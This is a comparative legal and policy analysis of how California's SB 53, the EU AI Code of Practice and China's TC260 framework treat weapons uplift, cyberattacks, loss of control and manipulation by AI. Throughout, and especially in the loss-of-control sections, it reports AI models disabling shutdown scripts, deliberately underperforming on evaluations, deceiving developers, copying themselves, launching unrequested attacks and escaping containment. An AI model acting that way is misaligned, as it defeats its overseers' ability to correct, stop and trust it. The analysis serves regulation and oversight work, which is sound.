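All three sets of rules cover AI models that help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and they agree more closely on this than on any other harm. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers (in their model reports) and government bodies that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI as a credible possibility. The rules differ much more on cyberattacks, particularly those that people direct.

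### How each text describes the weapons risk

SB 53's weapons provision applies only if a model provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025, unofficial copy) covers the risk of enabling CBRN attacks or accidents. This includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing their potential impact, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. Because the Code covers "related weapons or materials", a model could pose this risk without helping anyone finish a weapon.

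TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Version 2.0 warned instead of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons, in the translation Sheehan and Singer quote. Here "loss of control" means the spread of dangerous knowledge, which can happen while people remain fully in control of the model. Version 3.0 still lists weapons misuse.

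Version 1.0 described what a person gains from a model, much as the Code does. Version 2.0 focused more on where the knowledge is. According to China Daily, it said that developers often train models on broad datasets, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Both versions advised developers to exclude sensitive data on these weapons and on missiles from training. The definitions in SB 53 and the Code don't prescribe any such method.

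Excluding the data would help most if a model could learn the dangerous material only from a few identifiable documents, and less if it could work out the missing steps from ordinary chemistry and biology, which developers can hardly leave out of a general model. Version 2.0 also warned that extremists might acquire weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents while answering a question. Filtering the training data does not affect those documents. Version 1.0 had two other measures that might help: removing features people could abuse, and tracing the end use of AI systems to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction.

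Chinese concern about weapons extends beyond TC260. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a white paper that appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses.

None of the three weapons descriptions includes a casualty figure, although SB 53 sets one separately. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as consistent with the most severe tier of China's natural disaster relief plan. That suggests California and China have similar ideas of catastrophe, but TC260 hasn't adopted the plan's figures as a test for AI.

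### Missiles, accidents and the level of help

The table applies the weapons provisions to the cases where their results are most likely to differ. It assumes that the harm would be large enough to count under SB 53 and that the model contributed materially to it. The entries for the Governance Framework are based on the wording of versions 1.0 and 2.0.

| What the model does | SB 53's weapons route | The Code's CBRN risk | Governance Framework's weapons entry |
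|---|---|---|---|
| Helps build a missile with an ordinary explosive warhead | No | Not by name | Yes |
| Helps build a radiological "dirty bomb" | Yes | Yes | Not by name; "nuclear" is closest |
| Helps someone steal a finished chemical weapon | Only if it also helps with the release | Yes | Probably: version 1.0 mentions acquiring weapons |
| Helps a legitimate laboratory that then has an accident | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |
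| Gives a beginner useful help below expert level | No | Yes, if it lowers barriers significantly | Yes |
| Helps an expert make a weapon deadlier | Yes, if the help is expert-level | Yes, if the increase is significant | Yes, on version 2.0's wording |

Missiles are the clearest difference in subject matter. SB 53 would probably still cover a missile carrying nerve agent, because designing the missile helps release a chemical weapon. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes capabilities for acquiring or proliferating "other such" weapons besides CBRN, so a signatory would have reason to consider conventional missiles but would have to apply the general legal test to them.

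Accidents matter because some of the most worrying requests come from people with no apparent wish to hurt anyone. According to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that researchers had used its Claude model for questionable experiments. Some tried to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and others tried to adapt highly pathogenic bird flu to mammals. Some also tried to bypass the model's safeguards or hide the purpose of their work.

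Suppose such a virus escaped and killed 500 people. The Code would cover the risk because it includes accidents and materials. Under SB 53, coverage would depend on whether the virus was a "weapon". The ordinary meaning of that word implies an intention to cause harm, so the weapons provision probably wouldn't apply if the researchers had wanted only to study the virus. One could argue, however, that any virus deliberately made more dangerous is a weapon.

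"Expert-level" is harder to interpret because SB 53 doesn't define it, but the phrase most naturally describes the quality of the help, whoever receives it. A beginner may benefit most from something more basic, such as an explanation of a mistake that any competent technician would spot. If that explanation made the difference between failure and success, it would count as significantly lowering a barrier under the Code, but it might not be expert-level assistance under SB 53.

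The problem is different when the model helps someone who is already an expert. A trained virologist might get advice as good as a colleague's, which is clearly expert-level, but might have succeeded without it. Under SB 53, the question would then be whether the model materially contributed to the harm and whether the same information was already public. The Code deals with this case more directly, because a signatory can ask how much worse the attack would be with the model's help.

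### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written tests suggest that models can already give expert-level advice on some laboratory problems. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts, found that models outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to ZDNet Korea's *인류 통제 벗어날 수도* (2026). Such advice may still be of little use to someone who has never handled cells. According to a 2025 RAND report cited by The Straits Times, making a working biological weapon would still require specialised expertise and physical laboratory work.

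In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help in practice. In a trial from June to August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet only. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

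The main measure was whether participants completed the whole workflow. Four of the 77 people in the group with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that the models made people worse at the task.

The group using the models had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, with the largest difference in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). Combining the results, the researchers estimated that model assistance made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the real effect could be a moderate reduction or a large increase. The researchers made this estimate after seeing the data, which is another reason to give it less weight than the main result.

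Only nine people finished the workflow, so the trial couldn't rule out an important effect on completion either. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two completion rates, so the trial might easily have missed a doubling of the chance of finishing. Small improvements can also compound. If a model made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high. The completion rates show no sign of this, but nine completions are too few to rule it out.

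The trial is still the best direct evidence of its kind, because it measured what people did in a laboratory. It counts against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists over a summer. It is weaker evidence about the stronger models of 2026 or about people with more practice using them. Participants also didn't have to obtain a dangerous pathogen, avoid detection or release anything, so the trial covers only some of the steps needed for an attack.

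### Why the average does not settle the legal tests

An average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose 1,000 people use a model to attempt a difficult laboratory procedure. The model makes no difference to 990 of them, but it raises the chance of success from 5% to 50% for the ten who already have some training. The average success rate would rise by less than half a percentage point, which a trial of 153 people could not detect, but those ten are the people a developer should worry about.

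Under SB 53, one capable user could be enough to create a catastrophic risk. A trial that found no average benefit would suggest that attacks by beginners are less likely, but it wouldn't show that the model's advice was below expert level or that nobody could use it. A large average benefit wouldn't establish a catastrophic risk either, because injuring 51 people takes much more than completing a laboratory task.

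The Code's test has two parts, and a trial with novices addresses only the first, whether the model significantly lowers barriers. It can't show whether the model would make a skilled group's attack much more harmful. The Code also requires signatories to evaluate a model with as much skill in using it as the likely attackers would have. If a signatory's scenario involves a trained biologist who knows how to use the model, results from novices are a poor substitute for results from people with similar skills.

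Evidence about novices is even less relevant to the Governance Framework. If a model can supply knowledge about biological weapons, the risk fits the entry in version 2.0 even if no beginner in a trial could use that knowledge. The trial might help someone judge how serious the risk is, but TC260's grading factors do not include a measure of uplift.

The developer therefore needs several kinds of evidence. Trials with beginners help assess one group of potential attackers, while tests with specialists can show whether the model improves on what they can already do. The developer also needs an estimate of who might attempt an attack, which laboratory trials cannot provide.

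### Which cyberattacks count

SB 53's cyberattack provision excludes attacks carried out under meaningful human oversight. It therefore would not cover a model that let a small criminal gang carry out cyberattacks that would otherwise take a large one, as long as the gang supervised the model.

A cyberattack started by a person might still be covered if the model also evaded the control of its developer or user. It is less clear whether this applies when a hacker tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The developer has lost some control over how people use the model, but the statute refers to a model "evading" control, and here the hacker did the evading. Treating every successful trick as evasion would cover most of the human-directed attacks that lawmakers removed from the bill.

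The Code covers the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", whoever directs them. As with weapons, signatories consider whether a model significantly lowers barriers to an attack or increases its possible impact. Its examples range from finding vulnerabilities automatically to increasing the scale of an attack. The wording fits human attackers best, since "enabling" suggests the model is helping somebody. But the examples are not exhaustive, so an attack the model starts by itself could also count. A signatory would probably assess such an attack under loss of control as well.

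The Code's category is limited to cyberattacks that are both "large-scale" and "sophisticated". A million crude scam emails written by a model would be large-scale but not very sophisticated. Helping a spy enter one well-protected computer might be too small in scale, unless that computer controlled something critical.

TC260's Governance Framework has separate entries for the two kinds of attack. One covers people who use instructions in ordinary language to produce a complex attack. The other covers agents that break rules while pursuing a legitimate goal, form an intention to attack and carry it out themselves. TC260 says that severe cases of the second kind could cause widespread incidents without warning, but the entry also covers smaller attacks.

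In a third entry, on defence, TC260 warns that security systems based on fixed rules and known samples may fail against automated attacks that adapt, and that uneven AI development could upset the balance of security in cyberspace. It thus treats weaker defences as a risk in their own right. In the Code, the balance between offence and defence is only a possible source of systemic risk, and SB 53's definition doesn't mention it.

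### When people choose the targets

A real attack shows why California's limit is hard to apply. The Straits Times, citing the security company Check Point, reports that someone used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to attack nine Mexican government agencies. The attack compromised about 400 million tax, patient, electoral and other records between December 2025 and February 2026. The models probed systems, exploited weaknesses and extended the attacker's access. The attacker gave them tasks and left them to work out the steps in between.

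That attack may have been too small to count as catastrophic under SB 53, despite the number of records. Copying a database doesn't take it away from its owner, so it isn't clear that the agencies lost close to $1 billion in property. But suppose a similar operation wiped the databases and caused $1.5 billion in damage, with a person choosing the targets and a frontier model doing 90% of the work. That proportion is realistic, since the International AI Safety Report found that attackers had used models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, according to ZDNet Korea.

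On one reading of "meaningful", this attack falls outside the route because a person was in charge of it. The attacker decided whom to attack and could look at the results and stop at any time. The statute refers to oversight, intervention or supervision, so any one of these, if meaningful, is enough to exclude the attack. The bill's history supports this reading. If lawmakers deliberately removed assistance with cyberattacks, courts should be reluctant to restore it by treating a directed attack as unsupervised.

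The other reading concerns the harmful conduct itself. Oversight and supervision normally happen during an attack, while choosing a target happens before it. Someone who names a victim and returns the next morning for the results hasn't supervised the steps in any ordinary sense, and might not understand them or be able to correct them. The word "meaningful" also has to exclude some human involvement, or it would add nothing.

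| What the person does | Reading based on overall direction | Reading based on the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every command | Outside the route | Outside the route |
| Chooses the target and approves each stage | Outside | Probably outside |
| Chooses the target and waits for the results | Outside | Inside |
| Requests harmless work, and the model attacks someone without being noticed | Inside | Inside |

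The second reading seems better for the third row, since the person has directed the attack but not overseen it. This is far from certain, and a developer could reasonably take the first reading until a court or the legislature settled the question. The second reading also leads to an odd result. An attacker who checks the model's work carefully may do more damage than one who doesn't, but only the careful attack falls outside the route.

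Whether the limit makes sense depends on what one thinks a frontier AI law is for. Criminals caused expensive damage with cyberattacks long before these models existed, and hacking laws still apply to them. Security professionals use the same model abilities to find and fix weaknesses. If any help with an attack counted, the route could cover almost every model that writes good code.

These reasons justify excluding minor help, but not major help. A model that lets five people do what previously needed fifty helps a great deal, even if the five supervise it constantly. The Code's requirement of a "significant" change seems to fit the working group's idea of marginal risk better than a test of who supervised the model would.

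The limit also affects what companies must report. Suppose criminals closely direct a model in a ransomware attack on a hospital, and three patients die. SB 53 wouldn't require a report if nobody had lost control of the model, stolen its weights or been deceived by it, because the harm would be too small and humans would have directed the attack. A signatory of the Code would have to make an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days of learning that it was involved in a death. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties apply even if the model led to the harm only indirectly.

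### Attacks that need less direction

AISI's 2026 findings suggest that attackers will have to make fewer decisions themselves. The institute found that the strongest models could carry out long sequences of steps against simulated networks without a person guiding them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported faster progress than the earlier trend. Simulations can make attacks look easier than they are, particularly if nobody is defending the network, so these results don't show how often a model would succeed against a well-protected company.

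In September, AISI reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned task in more than a quarter of simulated runs. On a real network, such an attack could fall within SB 53's cyberattack route on either reading, provided nobody was supervising the model and the damage was large enough. It would also match TC260's entry on autonomous attacks almost exactly.

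Other researchers are more concerned about human attackers using the same abilities. In April 2026, AI scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in London and agreed a statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) summarises. The scientists warned that non-state groups with limited technical ability could master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. The summary gives no probability for this forecast. If it proves right, a signatory to the Code would have to consider the danger however the groups worked. A Californian developer that took the narrower view of the cyberattack route could leave most of this danger out of its catastrophic risk assessment, because people would still be choosing the targets.

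## Loss of control compared

California, the EU and China all name loss of control as a danger of advanced AI, but they use the phrase differently. California's SB 53 focuses on whether a model evades control and how much harm could follow, while the EU's Code focuses on whether people can still direct and stop the model. In 2024, China's TC260 described a distant future in which machines seized power, and by 2026 it was also describing how models had reportedly behaved in tests. Loss of control can also overlap with cyberattacks, since an AI agent that attacks a network without instructions has escaped control, at least for a while.

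### Evading control and losing it

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the third route to catastrophic risk is a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Evasion counts only if an incident above the statute's casualty or property threshold is also foreseeable. If a model copied itself to a rented server and then did nothing, it would have evaded control, but the developer would still have to assess whether harm on that scale might follow.

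Large developers must consider this question before release, because the internal risks their frameworks must cover include "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The Code specifies loss of control as a risk, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its possible sources include misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), self-replication, deception and power-seeking. A signatory must assess this risk without first showing that anyone could get hurt, and estimates the probability and severity of harm later. It might judge the risk acceptable if a model sometimes deceives its testers but is too weak to do much damage.

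"Evading", the term in SB 53, describes something a model does, but people can also lose control of a model that has done nothing to escape. For example, a hospital might depend so heavily on a model to run its wards that staff can't switch it off without endangering patients. The Code's wording arguably covers this case, because people have lost the practical ability to shut the model down. SB 53's provision on evading control doesn't, because the model hasn't evaded anyone's control.

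Theft of a model is harder to classify. If criminals steal the weights and run the model themselves, the developer has lost control, but the model is still doing what people tell it. This isn't evasion in the ordinary sense, and it is doubtful whether it is loss of control under the Code either. The Code deals with theft mainly through a separate commitment on security. The AI Office's text requires signatories to protect a model against theft and unauthorised access throughout its life, unless it is less capable than some model whose parameters anyone can download.

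The words "or user" in SB 53 also should not be read so broadly that refusing a user's request counts as evasion. Otherwise, a working safeguard that makes a model refuse to help its user make nerve gas would satisfy part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

### How China's wording changed

| Version | Wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (9 September 2024) | AI "attempting to seize control from humans" | Last of the ethical risks |
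| 2.0 (15 September 2025) | "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", with AI "competing with humanity for control" | A scenario among the derivative risks, with a new principle on preventing loss of control |
| 3.0 (14 September 2026) | Models may "actively deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions" (translated) | Inherent risks of models, with the principle retained |

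AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) covers loss of control under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. According to SESEC, the English text is TC260's own, so the resemblance to science fiction doesn't come from a translator.

TC260 offered almost no remedy for this risk in 2024. It listed two measures against ethical risks: one concerned discrimination, and the other called for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety. Those controls might help with a runaway system, but they would help equally with an ordinary breakdown. Elsewhere, the first version used "loss of control" to mean ordinary breakdowns caused by improper use or outside attacks.

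The scenario hardly changed in version 2.0, as quoted in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS. TC260 added a sudden leap in intelligence and kept the references to resources, copying, self-awareness and the search for power. More importantly, TC260 made keeping AI "always under human control" part of a governing principle, and developers were to test their models regularly for signs that people might lose control of them. Sheehan and Singer also found a proposal for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations, and a requirement that humans keep the final decision at critical stages.

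In version 3.0, TC260 describes behaviour a developer can look for. To complete a task, a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or bypass safety protections. The accompanying box mentions models that disabled a shutdown script and others that noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse to get a more favourable result. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports but names neither the reports nor the models, so the box is weak evidence of how often this behaviour occurs.

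TC260's introduction to the risk classes still says that AI might even escape human control. A laboratory can test whether a model obeys a stop command, but there is no accepted test for whether it has become self-aware. The principle has also become more concrete, and now singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control as a prominent risk.

### California's critical safety incidents

SB 53 covers many smaller events through its second defined term, the critical safety incident. Frontier developers must report all four kinds of critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services.

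| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised alteration or removal | One death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm above the catastrophic risk threshold, on the natural reading |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | One death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

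The statute doesn't limit its branch on stolen or altered weights to human thieves. A model copying its own weights out of the company could qualify if someone were hurt as a result. The injury doesn't have to be serious, so a broken finger would qualify. It's harder to say how directly the injury must follow from the theft or alteration. If a thief uses the stolen model to plan a poisoning six months later, the poisoning seems to result from the theft, but a developer could argue that the thief's own decision broke the causal link.

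**A catastrophic risk that materialises.** Suppose a developer foresaw that its model could help with a nerve agent attack killing 500 people, and an attack then kills three. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm above the threshold, so it is more natural to say that it materialises only when harm of that size occurs. The three deaths would then have to fit another branch. One could also say that the risk has materialised on a small scale.

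SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but it doesn't define "loss of control". Its definition of catastrophic risk uses a different phrase, "evading the control", and courts often presume that different words in a statute have different meanings. On that approach, the reporting provision could cover a model that stops responding because of a fault. If a frontier model running warehouse robots doesn't respond to a stop command and a robot breaks a worker's arm, the developer would have to report it. If the same fault started an $800 million fire but injured nobody, this provision wouldn't apply, because it doesn't cover property damage.

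**Deception of the developer.** This branch can apply even if nobody is hurt, but it has several other conditions. The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer, so tricking a customer or an outside company isn't enough. A model that fails to mention what it has done is a borderline case. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Lying during a test of whether the model will lie is therefore excluded, but altering logs during an ordinary programming test could be covered.

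Finally, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that hides a failed software test to get a better score has deceived its developer, but probably hasn't made a disaster more likely. If it turned off monitoring to keep unauthorised access to a power company's network, the developer would have much more reason to report it. Even this branch depends indirectly on the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, because they are part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

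Under the four branches, an agent could escape, break into another company and destroy $900 million of data without triggering a report, as long as it injured nobody and did not deceive its developer.

A developer normally has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised yearly summary, but individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public may learn how many models got out of control but not which developers made them.

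The contrast between assessment and reporting is sharper in the Code, which requires signatories to assess loss of control even if no harm has occurred but ties several reporting deadlines to deaths or disruption. The deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is the most relevant to escaped models, since an escape often involves breaking into a system. The reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, so an incident during training can count.

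### Should loss of control count without harm?

The best reason to count loss of control by itself is that people might be unable to reverse it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". A rule based on visible harm works when somebody can still step in after the first injury, as when inspectors close a leaking chemical plant. It doesn't work if a model has copied itself to servers that inspectors don't know about, because they can't shut it down.

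If a model copied itself to three such servers and then did nothing for four months, SB 53 might not require the developer to report anything during that time, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that met the fourth branch. Yet those months could be the best opportunity to find the copies.

Loss of control can also be hard to detect. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out that most governance frameworks assume a human can observe a system, evaluate it and intervene. When OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026, OpenAI didn't detect the activity until another company had begun tracking the attack. If a company can miss an escape while outside systems are under attack, it may well miss one that causes no damage at first. A rule that covered loss of control even without damage wouldn't solve this unless it also required monitoring, because a developer can't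 report what it hasn't noticed.

Weng (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School, makes a similar case for early action in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. Weng uses the Chernobyl accident as a metaphor for an AI disaster, criticises existing work for concentrating on processes and results, and proposes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and systems with enough redundancy to tolerate faults. In nuclear safety, engineers count the failure of a cooling system as serious even if the backup works and no radiation escapes. The comparison is useful, but AI developers have no way to detect a loss of control as reliably as a reactor's instruments detect a cooling failure.

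The main reason for requiring harm is that loss of control is hard to define, and a loose definition would cover almost everything. Tsinghua CISS found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed its own. Under this definition, people have lost control if a system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if they can't effectively oversee and intervene in its operation. The first half is far too broad for a rule about disasters, since it would cover a translation program that mistranslates a menu. The second half is closer to what worries people, but it doesn't specify how much oversight counts as effective.

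The glossary also borrows two tests from international law that courts developed to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. The glossary suggests that both tests could apply to AI by analogy.

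The overall control and effective control tests would produce very different results. Under the first, a company that trains an agent, gives it tools and sets its goals might have control of it even while it works unattended. Under the second, the agent would be out of control whenever it took a step that nobody had ordered, although agents are built to take such steps. Neither test fits the problem well, because both were designed to decide who is responsible for an act, and a company may be responsible for an agent it can no longer stop.

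Loss of control is also difficult to measure. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a good result may be a poor guide to its behavior in use. A bad result can also be misleading, since testers sometimes set up artificial situations in which disobedience is the easiest way to finish a task. Requiring an injury gives regulators something they can verify, but waiting for one is risky because a developer can't rely on a clean test result to show that the model is still under control.

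The amount of evidence a rule requires should depend on the action it triggers. An unnecessary report takes a company a few hours, and a regulator with many reports might notice a pattern that no single company could see. So there is a good case for requiring companies to report specific events even when nobody is injured, such as a model copying itself without permission or continuing after a stop command. Ordering a company to shut down its main product does far more damage, and a single ambiguous test result would be a poor reason to do it. Under SB 53's fourth branch, deception can already count before anyone gets hurt. Its weakness is that the developer decides whether the deception shows increased catastrophic risk, and a company that can't explain how a strange new behaviour would kill 50 people may decide that it doesn't.

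### What Chinese officials mean by "controllable"

Chinese official texts often say that AI should be "controllable" (可控). Xinhuanet (新华网) lists ensuring that AI is safe and controllable among the guiding principles of version 3.0. The next day, according to ETV Bharat, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" to describe the purpose of China's laws, policies and ethical rules.

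Sometimes the word has a technical meaning close to the Code's. TC260 writes that unexpected behaviour by models makes it harder to control them in operation, interrupt them and evaluate their safety effectively. According to The Standard, the May 2026 policy on agents similarly says that users should know what an agent has decided on its own and keep the final say. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that bypass test environments and attack real production systems.

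The word also has a political meaning. In a commentary that Jiang describes, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that version 2.0 had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He said the aim was to protect national security and social stability as well as humanity's long-term survival. A model that obeys its user perfectly could still threaten social stability in this sense, for instance by writing political material that the authorities want to suppress.

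Sheehan and Singer state the connection more bluntly, describing a fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". This is their interpretation rather than TC260's wording, and it doesn't fit every use of the term. A circuit breaker on a factory robot, for example, is there to protect workers under any government. But when an official promises to keep AI under human control, "human" may include the state as well as the operator.

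"Controllable" also has an older industrial meaning. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to adopt more "secure and controllable" technology, partly to make them less dependent on foreign suppliers. Version 3.0's entry on supply cut-offs reflects the same concern, although a shortage of foreign chips is unrelated to whether a model follows instructions.

Chinese state media have also invoked loss of control to make a diplomatic argument. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) quotes a Global Times editorial arguing that excluding China from global AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The editorial applies the term to AI development worldwide and proposes including China as the remedy. Channel NewsAsia describes Chinese policymakers as generally confident that standards, regulation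 and state oversight can contain the risks. That confidence may make it easier for them to discuss loss of control openly.

A model can be under technical control without being under state control, most obviously when it is open. Someone who downloads a model's weights can stop the program at any time, so it may be easy to control technically, but neither the developer nor a regulator can recall every copy. TC260 lists this as a weakness of open models, noting that users may remove the safeguards and that nobody can repair all the copies at once. It also criticises closed models, because the company that makes them sets the safety rules alone and outsiders have trouble checking them. A Chinese developer that wants to call its model controllable therefore has to say who can control it, not only that it can be switched off.

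## Manipulation and information harms compared

A model under its operator's control can still do harm by changing what people believe. Someone might use it to hold a million private conversations with voters before an election, or to give a judge a false account of a case. California's SB 53 leaves out this kind of harm, while the EU's Code makes it one of the four risks every signatory must assess. China's Governance Framework covers it in several entries, some of which also cover speech that is merely unwelcome to the state.

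### Manipulation as a method in SB 53

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention persuasion, elections or false information. If a model swung a national election, that alone would not meet the definition, because a changed vote is neither an injury nor a loss of property.

Manipulation can still be the method behind a harm that SB 53 counts. The statute's list of crimes includes theft by false pretences, or obtaining property by lying. An unsupervised model might do this by talking a bank's staff into transferring $1.2 billion in one operation. A model that persuaded an employee to turn off its monitoring might be evading control. But in both cases, changing someone's beliefs counts only because of what it leads to.

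### The elements of harmful manipulation

The AI Office's text describes risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

"Strategic" most naturally means that somebody is following a plan, whether a political party, a foreign intelligence service or possibly the model itself. A chatbot that flatters users into false beliefs, because people rated flattery highly during training, isn't obviously following a plan, even if it misleads millions. A signatory might still have to consider that danger separately, since the Code's list of examples includes both public mental health and false content.

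"Distortion" is the hardest element to interpret. The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, but it has no entry for distortion or persuasion. Because the definition of harmful manipulation lists persuasion and deception as alternatives, a campaign could presumably distort beliefs without lying, for instance by showing each voter only the facts most likely to frighten them.

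EU consumer law offers some guidance on what the Code might mean by "distortion". Under the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader distorts consumers' behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems uses very similar words, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on that ban distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. If the Code uses the word in the same sense, openly giving a voter accurate and relevant facts would not count as distortion, however persuasive the facts were.

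The Code doesn't set a minimum size for a "large" population. A campaign that sent a different message to each of 100,000 people would probably qualify, and the Code's reference to personalised targeting suggests that the drafters had such campaigns in mind. Targeting a single high-stakes decision-maker, such as a central bank governor or a general in a crisis, could also be enough. A chatbot that manipulated one teenager would not meet this element, even if the harm was severe.

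The Code doesn't require the influence to be hidden, although people often describe the risk that way. It refers to capabilities used "particularly" where people are unaware of the influence or can't reasonably detect it, which makes concealment an aggravating feature. An AI canvasser that introduced itself as an AI could therefore still pose the risk. The Code also uses "particularly" to single out long conversations. A signatory doesn't need to show that any election result would change.

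The Code is weaker once manipulation has happened. None of its incident deadlines mentions manipulation. A signatory that discovered an influence campaign would probably have to report it as a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, for which the deadline is 15 days. If the campaign ran in the week before a vote, the report could arrive after the result.

### The Chinese entries

According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 of the Governance Framework lists cognitive warfare, information cocoons, damage to cultural diversity, and illegal information that threatens ideological security. Chinese officials use "ideological security" to mean protecting the ideas on which the Communist Party bases its rule.

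Most of these entries go back to 2024. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI-generated content could spread false information and threaten people's lives and property, national security and ideological security. An information cocoon forms when a personalised service keeps supplying more of what a user likes, until the user sees little else. TC260 did not define cognitive warfare, but gave examples such as fake news and videos, extremist propaganda, interference in other countries' internal affairs, and social media bots that gain "agenda-setting power".

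Chinese scholars and officials use "cognitive warfare" in slightly different ways. Jia and Wang (2025), two international relations scholars writing in a Peking University journal, treat it as something many international actors can do. They argue that generative AI lets those actors produce material quickly and cheaply, and that this material evolves and causes long-lasting pollution of the information people rely on, which deepens division between states and raises the risk of conflict. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, describes it as something others do to China. In his September 2026 article, as reported in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he accused hostile forces of using deepfakes and automated commenters to mass-produce political rumours and stir up antagonism. He said this directly threatened China's political, institutional and ideological security.

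People can also manipulate what a model learns. In April 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that people were planting false material online for AI models to absorb, according to United Daily News' *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透* (2026). A small amount of false content could become a model's "standard answer". Most of the ministry's examples were commercial, such as fake product reviews, but it also warned that hostile foreign forces could use the method to smear the Party and the government.

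China's binding content rules predate the Governance Framework. Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The measures list false and harmful information as a separate category of prohibited content.

TC260's February 2024 requirements for generative AI services made providers test their models against these prohibitions. Providers had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and check that at least 90% of the answers were acceptable. Models also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of those they should answer. China has much more precise figures for acceptable speech than for weapons or loss of control.

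Rules on human-like companions, in force since July 2026, deal with a more personal kind of manipulation. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft prohibited emotional manipulation and content that encouraged suicide, and required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These provisions protect users from the product and have little to do with ideology, though the draft also banned content that endangered national security.

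### Why California leaves it out

SB 53's focus on casualties and property damage describes the omission without explaining it, since lawmakers chose what to count.

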